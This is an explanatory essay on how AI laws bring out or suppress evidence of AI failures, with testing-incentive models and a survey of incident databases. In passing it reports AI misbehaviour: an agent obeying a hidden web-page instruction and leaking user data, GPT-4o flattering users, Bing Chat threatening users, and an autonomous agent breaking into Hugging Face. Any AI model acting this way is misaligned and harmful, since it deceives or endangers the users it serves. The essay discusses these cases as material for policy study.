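# How AI regulation produces or suppresses evidence of failures

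## What counts as usable evidence of an AI failure

AI regulation consists of the laws, and voluntary substitutes for them, that governments and companies use to try to limit the harm AI does. Nearly all of it depends on somebody knowing how AI systems fail. The companies that build and run these systems hold most of that knowledge, and rules differ considerably in how much of it they bring out. Some require a company to describe each serious failure to an authority, while others give it a reason to keep quiet about failures or avoid looking for them.

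Four designs recur in AI regulation. An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority about any failure that meets stated conditions. In a transparency report, a company describes its system, tests or safety practices on a schedule or at release, whether or not anything went wrong. Liability lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation, and during the discovery stage of the lawsuit each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data. An outcome rule forbids or penalises a result, such as discrimination or serious harm, and lets the company decide how to avoid it.

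A record of an AI failure is usable evidence if people outside the company can obtain it, check it, compare it with other records, and use it to learn what caused the failure or how often such failures happen. Few records meet all these conditions. Anyone can obtain a newspaper story about a chatbot and a suicide, but such stories rarely explain what went wrong inside the system. A confidential filing with full technical logs may explain the cause, but the official who receives it can't share it.

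### From the event to the record

Before a failure becomes evidence, people have to notice and record it. The company then has to decide that it is reportable and file a report, someone has to check the report's contents, and outsiders have to get access.

AI failures are not always detected automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The developer may never learn of harm that is spread thinly over many users or that appears in another firm's product. Users also rarely report problems to the authorities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider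 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%.

The wording of a rule matters most when a company decides whether an event is reportable. Wei and Heim give an example from American data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then didn't disclose breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. Even a clear duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

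The table follows 1,000 failures of an imaginary product through these steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Failures left | Share kept | Designs that act mainly here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure happens | 1,000 | | Outcome rules |
| Someone notices it | 500 | 50% | Outcome rules, transparency reports |
| The company records it | 300 | 60% | Liability |
| It meets the reporting threshold | 30 | 10% | Incident-reporting duties |
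| The company files a report | 24 | 80% | Incident-reporting duties |
| The report has enough detail to find a cause | 12 | 50% | Incident-reporting duties, liability |
| Researchers can read it | 3 | 25% | All except outcome rules |

Outcome rules, such as penalties for discriminatory results, give companies a reason to prevent failures and perhaps to test for them, but the rules don't produce reports by themselves. A duty to publish test results can make a company run tests it would have skipped, though it will more often publish averages than individual cases. Liability can affect whether engineers record a finding, because the company may consider the extra loss it expects in lawsuits, fines or reputation if the finding is on paper. If there is a lawsuit later, discovery can force the company to hand over documents that were never in any filing, and some of these end up in public court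 files.

The shares multiply (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.003), so the stages that lose the largest share of failures leave the most room to raise the final count. Perfect compliance with the filing duty would raise it from 3 to 3.75. Loosening the threshold to cover 60 of the 300 recorded failures would raise it to 6, and opening every adequate report to researchers would raise it to 12.

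That arithmetic assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the others. Suppose the company, fearing publication, records only 100 failures instead of 300. Then 10 meet the threshold, 8 reach the authority, 4 have enough detail, and researchers read all 4. The researchers are slightly better off than before, but 200 failures are now missing from the company's own files.

### Seven tests

Seven tests separate records that teach something from records that merely exist: coverage, an exposure denominator, causal detail, independent checking, comparability, speed and access.

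Coverage means what share of failures is recorded and which kinds are missing. Aviation has a good figure for one narrow hazard. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's systems, where at least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. For AI, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, can say only that public databases record a fraction of the harms and favour sudden, dramatic events with English-language press coverage.

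An exposure denominator is a measure of how much people used a system, such as miles driven or conversations held, and it turns a count into a rate. Mengesha and colleagues explain why a bare count misleads. It mixes how readily people report, how widely companies have deployed the system, and how often harm occurs per use:

recorded incidents ≈ (share reported) × (amount of use) × (harm per use)

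If reports double in a year in which use also doubles, the product may be no more dangerous than before. A case study on chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm shows how unreliable counts can be. A search of one public database produced an estimate of 2 harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 matches included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite entries, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about numbers of users. The increase is not evidence that the danger rose several thousandfold, because almost all of it must come from the composite entries.

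Causal detail is the information an investigator needs to explain why a failure happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies this information for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser. For example, an agent might read a web page containing a hidden instruction and then send a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have filtered inputs badly (a system factor), the page was malicious (a contextual factor), and the agent misjudged whose instructions to follow (a cognitive error). To tell how much each contributed, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Public databases rarely hold any of this, because companies contribute voluntarily and the material is sensitive.

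Even the developer sometimes struggles to explain a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led its GPT-4o model to flatter users. It later suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Someone with only transcripts of the conversations could not have identified those changes as a possible cause.

Independent checking matters because a company has a stake in how its own failures are reported. Bommasani and colleagues add that even a candid developer can disclose only what it knows, which is not enough for a technology this new. They want outside evaluators, and they want the public to know how much access those evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were not free to disclose.

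Incident reports become hard to compare when even small details are left undefined. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define it, so one company may enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. It is also unsettled whether one flaw that recurs in a thousand deployments counts as one incident or a thousand.

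Faster reports usually contain less detail. For severe cases, Wei and Heim suggest a short notice soon after discovery, with the findings to follow. Databases that depend on press coverage can record incidents very late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents in one such database.

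Finally, access concerns who may read the record and in what form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' arrangements partly on whether officials have, since 2024, published records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents. This criterion is sensible because a reporting channel can exist on paper for years without anyone being able to show a case that went through it.

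### Regulators and researchers

Whether a record passes these tests can depend on who is using it. A regulator wants to know about a particular event soon, and which company was involved, so that it can order a fix or open a case. A researcher can usually wait and may not need the company's name, but does need many records in a common form, including routine ones in which nobody was harmed.

Wei and Heim describe the same split as one between accountability and safety learning, and find that systems serving both goals are rare. The two goals require conflicting designs, because people report their own mistakes more freely when the reader cannot punish them. In American aviation, pilots and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system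 has collected more than two million reports since 1975. But anonymous reports are hard to follow up, and a regulator needs to follow up to hold anyone to account.

Researchers' needs should not be the only standard. A filing can do some good even if no researcher reads it, although nobody else will then learn from it what failed. One study in Wei and Heim's review found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred firms from careless practices.

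### Incidents and near misses

Which failures get recorded depends on how an incident is defined, and the two most influential general definitions disagree. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm but has not is an AI hazard, so near misses count as hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the same two categories.

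The AI Incident Database, a public archive of press stories and other documents, uses a different standard. Its current rules, set out in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an event of alleged harm "or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm need only be alleged, because the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true. The database classes dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as issues. Its example is altered street signs that fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

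Atherton and McGregor illustrate the difference with a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The database treats this as near harm, and therefore as an incident, but under the OECD definition it is only a hazard. If the robot instead detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, the event would still fit the OECD's hazard category, but the database usually leaves out such cases because a built-in safeguard worked. Most laws stay close to the OECD's harm-based definition, with some exceptions for particular dangers.

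Excluding near misses discards a great deal of data. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. If a product has one injury and 300 near misses a month, and an update doubles its failure rate, the rise to 600 near misses would be hard to explain by chance, but the rise to two injuries could easily be chance. Someone who sees only the injuries will need months of further injuries to detect the change.

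No one knows whether AI has anything like the hospital ratio of near misses to harmful events, and public sources can't settle it. In an early classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 involved actual harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. Even if every unclear case was a near miss, there would be fewer than two near misses for each harmful event. The most likely explanation is that journalists rarely hear about near misses. The database also excludes cases where a built-in safeguard intervened, although the number of interventions is one of the better signs of an underlying problem.

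Other industries have procedures for handling near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules, which require investigation of near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking standards, which treat them as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields have made important reports hard to find. Chatbots make the problem worse, since a product with hundreds of millions of users constantly gives wrong answers that nobody acts on. This is a good argument against requiring a full report for each wrong answer, but a weaker one against asking for counts, or for full reports where a traceable chain of events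 came close to serious harm.

### Judging rules by the evidence they produce

These definitions matter more if a rule's value lies partly in what it lets people find out, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues. The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. It argues that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt duties to register models, assess and document risks, and report incidents, because those duties produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 such measures.

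Casper and colleagues also distrust the demand for evidence itself. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests spent decades asking for more research before anyone acted, and the paper sets quotations from those campaigns beside recent statements about AI to show how alike they sound. It counts Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 among the calls for evidence. Critics of that California bill, which covered the most advanced models, objected that it addressed harms nobody had observed. The paper adds that the evidence available at any moment reflects what companies chose to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it.

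*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence that public comments bring to US federal agencies. It also discusses a related concern, information capture, in which regulated parties gain control of a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

The tobacco comparison shows that a request for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any given request is one. Some of the people Casper and colleagues criticise want much the same measures as they do. One of their targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which argued that highly committal policy should rest on risks that "meet a high evidentiary standard". A year later Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which Newsom had requested in the month of his veto. It recommends policies that generate evidence, including incident reporting, and says that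 policymakers should consider predictions and simulations as well as observed harm. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much proof a substantive restriction needs.

Casper and colleagues dismiss the downsides of process rules too quickly. They say the downside of requiring registration for large models is some unnecessary paperwork for certain companies. They know that firms avoid writing dangers down and propose mandatory documentation as the remedy, but a company can document only what it has looked for. If a disclosure duty leads a company to look less, a list of enacted rules will not show the loss. Their February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions records which of the 15 measures each had adopted or proposed, but not what any of them had revealed.

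## Why a company may choose not to look for failures

A company about to release an AI system can test it for a particular defect or release it untested. Economists have studied this choice in other industries since the 1980s, mostly for drugs, consumer products and factory pollution, and one inequality summarizes much of what they found. The version below uses invented numbers and assumes that the test always finds the defect if there is one, that the company then fixes it, and that the company cares only about expected cost.

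### The decision to test

Suppose the test costs c and the system has the defect with probability p. If the defect goes undiscovered, it causes harm with damages of L. The company pays these only if somebody traces the harm to its system, which happens with probability q, so an undiscovered defect costs it qL on average. If the test finds the defect, the company pays f to fix it. It also bears R, the cost of the record, which is the extra loss it expects from lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation because the failure is now written down or disclosed.

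Not testing therefore costs pqL on average. Testing costs c for certain, plus f + R in the cases where the defect exists. Testing is cheaper when

p(qL − f − R) > c

Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0.3, L = $100 million, f = $5 million and c = $1 million. If R is $10 million, the left side is 0.1 × (30 − 5 − 10) = $1.5 million, which is more than the test costs, so the company tests. If R is $20 million, the left side falls to $0.5 million and the company doesn't test, even though the defect, the test and the repair are the same. The company breaks even at R = $15 million.

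The public would want the test every time, because it avoids an expected $10 million of harm for an expected $1.5 million (the test, plus a one-in-ten chance of paying for the repair). The company calculates differently because it expects to pay for only 30% of the harm, and because R is a loss to the company even where it compensates somebody else.

Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even cost of the record as qL − f − c/p. As defects become rarer, c/p grows quickly. At p = 0.05 the company stops testing once R passes $5 million, and at p = 0.01 it wouldn't test even if the record cost nothing. The company therefore has the least reason to look for rare failures, unless the damages are much larger than they are here.

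### Which terms the law changes

The table starts from the case where R is $10 million and the company tests, then changes one rule at a time. The directions of the effects are what one would expect from each design, but their sizes are made up.

| Change in the law | Terms that move | p(qL − f − R), $ million | Does the company test at a cost of 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.5 | Yes |
| Duty to report incidents that caused harm | q rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.5 | Yes |
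| Duty to report internal findings, harm or no harm | R rises from 10 to 20 | 0.5 | No |
| Transparency report that must include bad results | R rises from 10 to 18 | 0.7 | No |
| Liability with higher damages | L rises from 100 to 150, R from 10 to 15 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Liability with wider access to company documents | q rises from 0.3 to 0.35, R from 10 to 22 | 0.8 | No |
| Outcome rule with a $50 million fine for harm | L rises from 100 to 150 | 3.0 | Yes |

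A duty to report harm applies whether or not the company tested, so it makes ignorance riskier. But companies can avoid a duty to report internal findings by not looking for failures. This is awkward for anyone designing an AI law, because internal findings, like near misses, can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

Some of these rows could change sign if the rules were drafted differently. If a transparency report has to list the tests a company didn't run, customers and regulators can hold the omissions against it, so skipping a test carries a risk. An outcome rule leaves R unchanged only if the authority doesn't punish a company more severely for having known about the problem.

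If the law requires testing, the company has to spend c whatever it expects to find, but it still decides how hard to look. Each defect it finds saves it qL − f − R. When R is $20 million, that is a saving of $5 million, so the company has some reason to want the test to work. When R is $30 million, each defect it finds costs it $5 million, so it would prefer a test that satisfies the law and finds nothing.

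Lawmakers have trouble closing that gap by specifying which tests companies must run. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give examples from US product rules. Bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame but not whether the smoke was toxic. For AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessment. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, which lowers R in the model.

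### Duties to disclose

Polinsky and Shavell model the effect of disclosure duties on companies that risk losing sales rather than lawsuits. Each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Buyers know how risks vary across products but can't tell whether a particular firm has tested. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are only partly suspicious of silence, because some silent firms never tested and have no results to hide.

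An invented example shows the size of the effect. A product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer harm worth 4. If buyers expected no harm, ten would take it at a price of 0, and one fewer for each unit added to the price. The firm's maximum profit is 25 if buyers know the product is harmless, 9 if they know it is harmful, and 16 if they assume the average harm of 2. Suppose also that so few firms test their products that buyers assume average harm when a firm says nothing.

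- If the firm must disclose, testing brings it 25 or 9. The average is 17, so the test is worth 1.
- If it may keep quiet, testing brings it 25 or 16. The average is 20.5, so the test is worth 4.5.

The company will run a test that costs between 1 and 4.5 only if disclosure is voluntary. The difference between those two limits, 3.5, is the one-in-two chance of a bad result multiplied by the 7 in profit the company would lose by disclosing it, or pR in the notation above.

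An enforced duty to disclose makes it riskier for a firm to know about failures, and Polinsky and Shavell find that it also makes not knowing less damaging. Buyers can believe that a silent firm has no results to disclose, so they don't think less of its product.

They conclude that either regime can be better for society, and could not find a simple condition that separates the cases. They credit voluntary disclosure with leading more firms to test, which brings out more good news, but that is little use to a regulator who wants to know about failures. Two assumptions also make lost testing look less harmful than it would be for AI. Firms in the model can't make a product safer after learning how dangerous it is, and one firm's findings reveal nothing about another's product. Arnold and Llerena point out that a single software vulnerability may affect many companies.

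The basic result goes back to Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), who analysed testing and disclosure together in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, a working paper later published in 1985. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, summarise it as warning that mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to collect less information. For example, a drug company might limit its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever they found. Dranove and Jin describe testing in the model as costly, while Polinsky and Shavell say it was free. The result is stronger if testing was free, because a company that turns down a free test must be avoiding the answer.

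These models mostly assume that the authorities can enforce the duty. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, ask what happens when enforcement varies in strength. Their background case is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Merck had earlier failed to warn of these risks. After several such scandals, US law began to require drug companies to post basic trial results.

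In a model by Dahm and colleagues, an agency catches concealment with some probability and fines the firm. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also reduces the search for information, even when enforcement is too weak to stop the concealment. Part of the reason is that buyers worry less when inspectors look and find nothing, which helps a firm that never tested. The paper constructs a case in which the best policy lets some information stay hidden and sets the fine below the maximum. Still, most of the examples it explores suggest that enforcing disclosure rules makes society better off.

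### Liability and rewards for confessing

Polinsky and Shavell also ask how liability changes the picture. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model firms therefore take enough care, never pay, and face the same testing problem as before. Under strict liability a firm pays for all the harm it causes, and then it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. Buyers expect full compensation, so bad news doesn't put them off. This is a tidy result, but it needs every victim to recover in full, which in the testing inequality means q = 1. (If users can also protect themselves, a strictly liable firm has a reason to publish even bad results, because careful users have fewer accidents.)

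Where q is well below 1, liability can discourage a company from monitoring itself. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made this argument about crimes that employees commit at work, for which the company is legally responsible. Monitoring deters some employees, but it also produces evidence about those it fails to deter, which prosecutors can use against the company. If the second effect is larger, a heavier penalty leads to less monitoring.

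Suppose, in the testing model, that R arises because the record gives people whom the defect has already harmed a better chance of winning damages. Higher damages then encourage testing only while a defect that the company finds is less likely to end in a payout than one it leaves alone. If the extra chance of winning is 20%, doubling L from $100 million to $200 million raises the value of testing from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and the company starts to test. If it is 35%, the same doubling lowers that value from −$1.0 million to −$1.5 million.

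One remedy is to reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a violator will report if the reduced penalty is no higher than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. With a full penalty of $100 million and a 30% chance of detection, any reduced penalty up to $30 million is enough. A reduced penalty of exactly $30 million doesn't make violations more attractive, because the violator expects to pay the same amount whether or not it reports. The authority also saves the cost of investigating the companies that report.

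Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real companies stay silent anyway. The discount may be too small, and they think it often is. Companies may underestimate the chance of detection, or may know that it is low in their own case. A company may also not realise it has broken a rule, for instance because it doesn't know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

That last case is an exception in their model, but it is the central difficulty for AI. A discount large enough to make a company report defects it knows about may be too small to make it look for others. Suppose a company that reports and fixes a defect pays a reduced penalty of $20 million. If it already knows about the defect, it will report it, because $20 million plus $5 million is less than the $30 million it expects to lose by hiding it. If it doesn't know, it faces the choice in the original example with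 R at $20 million, and it won't test. The company will report a known defect at any penalty up to $25 million, but it will look for an unknown one only if the penalty is below $15 million. The $10 million difference between these limits is c/p.

In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) treat a firm's incentive to look for problems separately from its incentive to fix them. They start from the common complaint that firms audit themselves too little because they fear the findings will be used against them. They show that the conventional remedies are inadequate and propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated.

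In the example with R at $20 million, suppose a company that never looked has to pay $120 million instead of $100 million for harm traced to it. The value of testing rises to 0.1 × (36 − 5 − 20) = $1.1 million, just enough to pay for the test. But the authority must be able to tell a serious search from a token one, which is much the same problem it faces with a duty to test.

### What happened with environmental audits

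American environmental law tried several of these remedies. By 1991 Richard Stewart, the Justice Department's assistant attorney general for the environment, had acknowledged that many companies might avoid audit programmes because they feared being held liable for violations that nobody would otherwise have discovered. In a well-known Colorado case, the brewer Coors faced a significant fine for emissions problems that it had found itself and that regulators might never have detected.

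Several states responded by making audit documents privileged, so that opponents could neither demand them nor use them in court. Some also gave immunity from penalties to companies that reported their own violations. In December 1995 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a more limited policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct violations themselves.

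*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the cases filed under the EPA's policy with the violations that the agency's own enforcement uncovered. The violations that companies disclosed were minor by comparison. The testing model would predict this if the policy lowered R by enough for small violations but not for large ones. A more innocent explanation is that self-audits are good at catching small lapses and inspectors go where they expect serious trouble. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an estimate of how serious violations usually were would be too low if it relied on the self-reports.

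Guerrero and Innes followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and compared toxic pollution and government inspections, rather than reports, under the different state laws. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and enforcement activity, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Broader immunity raised pollution and led to more inspections, because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

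The testing inequality leaves out this second effect because it holds p fixed. A promise that lowers R encourages a company to look for defects. If the promise is broad enough to remove much of qL as well, the company has less reason to build a sound product, and p rises. Protection for candour therefore works best if it covers looking for and reporting defects but leaves the company liable for the harm they cause.

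Nobody in either study could count the audits that companies decided against. Any study of the theory faces this problem, because its main prediction is that some tests won't take place, and those tests leave no files for a researcher to find. The pollution figures are indirect evidence that the incentive is real, but they don't show how large it is for AI developers, whose products and legal exposure differ a great deal from a factory's.

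### What the models leave out

Companies test both to avoid lawsuits and to make a product that works, and the same test often serves both purposes. If the test in the original example also brought $0.6 million in better performance or fewer support calls, the company would run it even with R at $20 million, because 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 1. A high cost of the record would therefore probably discourage companies most from running tests with little commercial use, such as searches for rare and serious misuse.

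Reputation could make R smaller, or even turn it into a gain, because customers may trust a clean result more from a company that has admitted failures before. There is also a classic argument that firms will disclose voluntarily. The firm with the best product discloses to stand out, the next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is silent and buyers can tell that its product is the worst. Dranove and Jin list the strong assumptions behind this argument, including that disclosure is free and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

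Buyers often don't assume the worst when a seller withholds information. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports that players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and that the recipients were not suspicious enough. According to Dranove and Jin's review, restaurants usually did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulation required it. The review adds that cigarette makers avoided mentioning long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because raising it would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company with a comparatively safe model might reason the same way.

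Dahm and colleagues note that whistle-blowing, journalism and litigation can play the role of the inspecting agency in their model. A greater risk of leaks should therefore lead companies to conceal less but also to search less, since staff can't leak a finding the company never made. Protecting whistle-blowers is still worthwhile because it helps with everything a company already knows, but it also makes finding out more riskier for the company.

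Finally, some failures come to light whatever the company does, for example when a rival tests its products. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, show that firms have a reason to test each other's products, because proof of a violation can get a competitor's product blocked from sale. They also find that testing by a regulator crowds out testing by rivals and can reduce firms' efforts to comply. Leaving the testing to competitors works in industries with a moderate number of firms, each with a strong brand and high quality.

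Victims can also expose failures. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. If q were 0.6 in the original example, testing would be worth $3.5 million even with R at $20 million. But outsiders can raise q only for failures they can see, and a break-in at another company is much easier to see than a small bias spread across millions of answers.

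## Voluntary incident databases and what they miss

People outside the AI companies keep several public collections of AI failures. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database. No law requires anyone to contribute to these collections. Companies seldom do, which McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes to fear of lawsuits. The collections therefore depend on the press and on what courts, authorities and victims publish.

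### How an event gets in

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, at first with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, compares the database to the CVE list, a public list of numbered software vulnerabilities. According to the database's own history, contributors found early entries by running Google searches and reading the promising results on the first three pages. Now anyone can submit a report, and the database encourages people to do so even if they aren't sure an event qualifies.

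On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved away from a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, but the city suspended the service and posted a notice, which the AI Incident Database lists under Incident 1825. Editors decide whether to include an event by asking five questions set out by Atherton and McGregor: whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between them, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. For the causal link, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The bus crash easily qualifies. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of people doesn't qualify unless it has some serious consequence, and neither does an invented legal citation that a lawyer catches before filing.

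If a regulator later investigates the crash, the editors will add its findings to Incident 1825 rather than open a new entry. A drawn-out scandal therefore usually counts as one incident. The entry has fields for the developer, the operator, the system and whoever was harmed, but none for how far the buses had driven. It also doesn't yet include a cause for the crash, because the city reported the cause as unknown.

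Some of the material that editors reject is still informative. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of issues that had built up in the review queue in the two years after the database's launch.

The database hosts several schemes for classifying causes or harms, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every entry. The MIT tracker tries to fill this gap by using language models to classify the entries by severity, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, and type of risk at two levels of detail. In a pilot check, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the EU risk level they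 reached 0.56, while four of the models scored below zero against the experts' agreed answers.

After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other on all five classifications. But the team tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions, so the result may not hold for other incidents. They plan a larger check. The tracker also can't include events that the AI Incident Database missed.

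The AIAAIC Repository covers a wider range of events. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its definition includes sudden events that become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and that cause or could cause harm. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy. It reviews each submission against a user guide. Anyone can filter the entries by location, industry, technology and type of transparency, but only premium members can filter by impact, according to a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. The same description gives an outdated total of more than 1,000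 entries.

Software compiles the OECD's monitor from news articles. It starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary, fills in details such as the type of harm and the country, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor. New articles can be added to an entry for four days. The OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate entries, so a long-running story can be counted several times.

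These rules produce very different collections. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Iowa's plan for spending its settlement with Meta as an incident, whereas the AI Incident Database normally files a settlement under the event that led to it. The monitor also counted researchers' demonstration that AI tools could match voters in the US state of Georgia to their ballots. The AI Incident Database normally classifies a demonstration without a victim as an "issue" rather than an incident.

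The monitor is a poor source on near misses, even though the OECD's hazard category includes them. Eight of the 17 entries at the top of the list that week were hazards, and all eight were warnings, proposals, research or worries about a new product. Two of them appear to cover the same call by AI executives to slow development.

### What the counts measure

The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September, so entries can disappear. The drop may be because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying all older entries.

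The AI Incident Database is much smaller but has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported more than 750 incidents, and the database had 1,200 by October 2025. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the home page was 1828.

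The table shows how many numbers the editors assigned in each period. It draws on quarterly roundups by Daniel Atherton, one of the editors (Atherton, 2025, in *AI Incident Roundup*; Atherton, February 2026; Atherton, May 2026; Atherton, August 2026). The last row uses the home page and covers three and a half months.

| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
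| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

Some of this growth comes from the editors' own choices. Atherton says that AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to look closely at local coverage and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 entries for May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Many entries also describe older events, as only about a third of the first 122 in that batch are dated between May and July 2026, and one is dated 2020. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

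Wider use and heavier press coverage can also raise the incident count even if harm per use doesn't rise. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety either, because it also falls when coverage of other AI topics, such as company profits, grows.

### A comparison with compulsory reports

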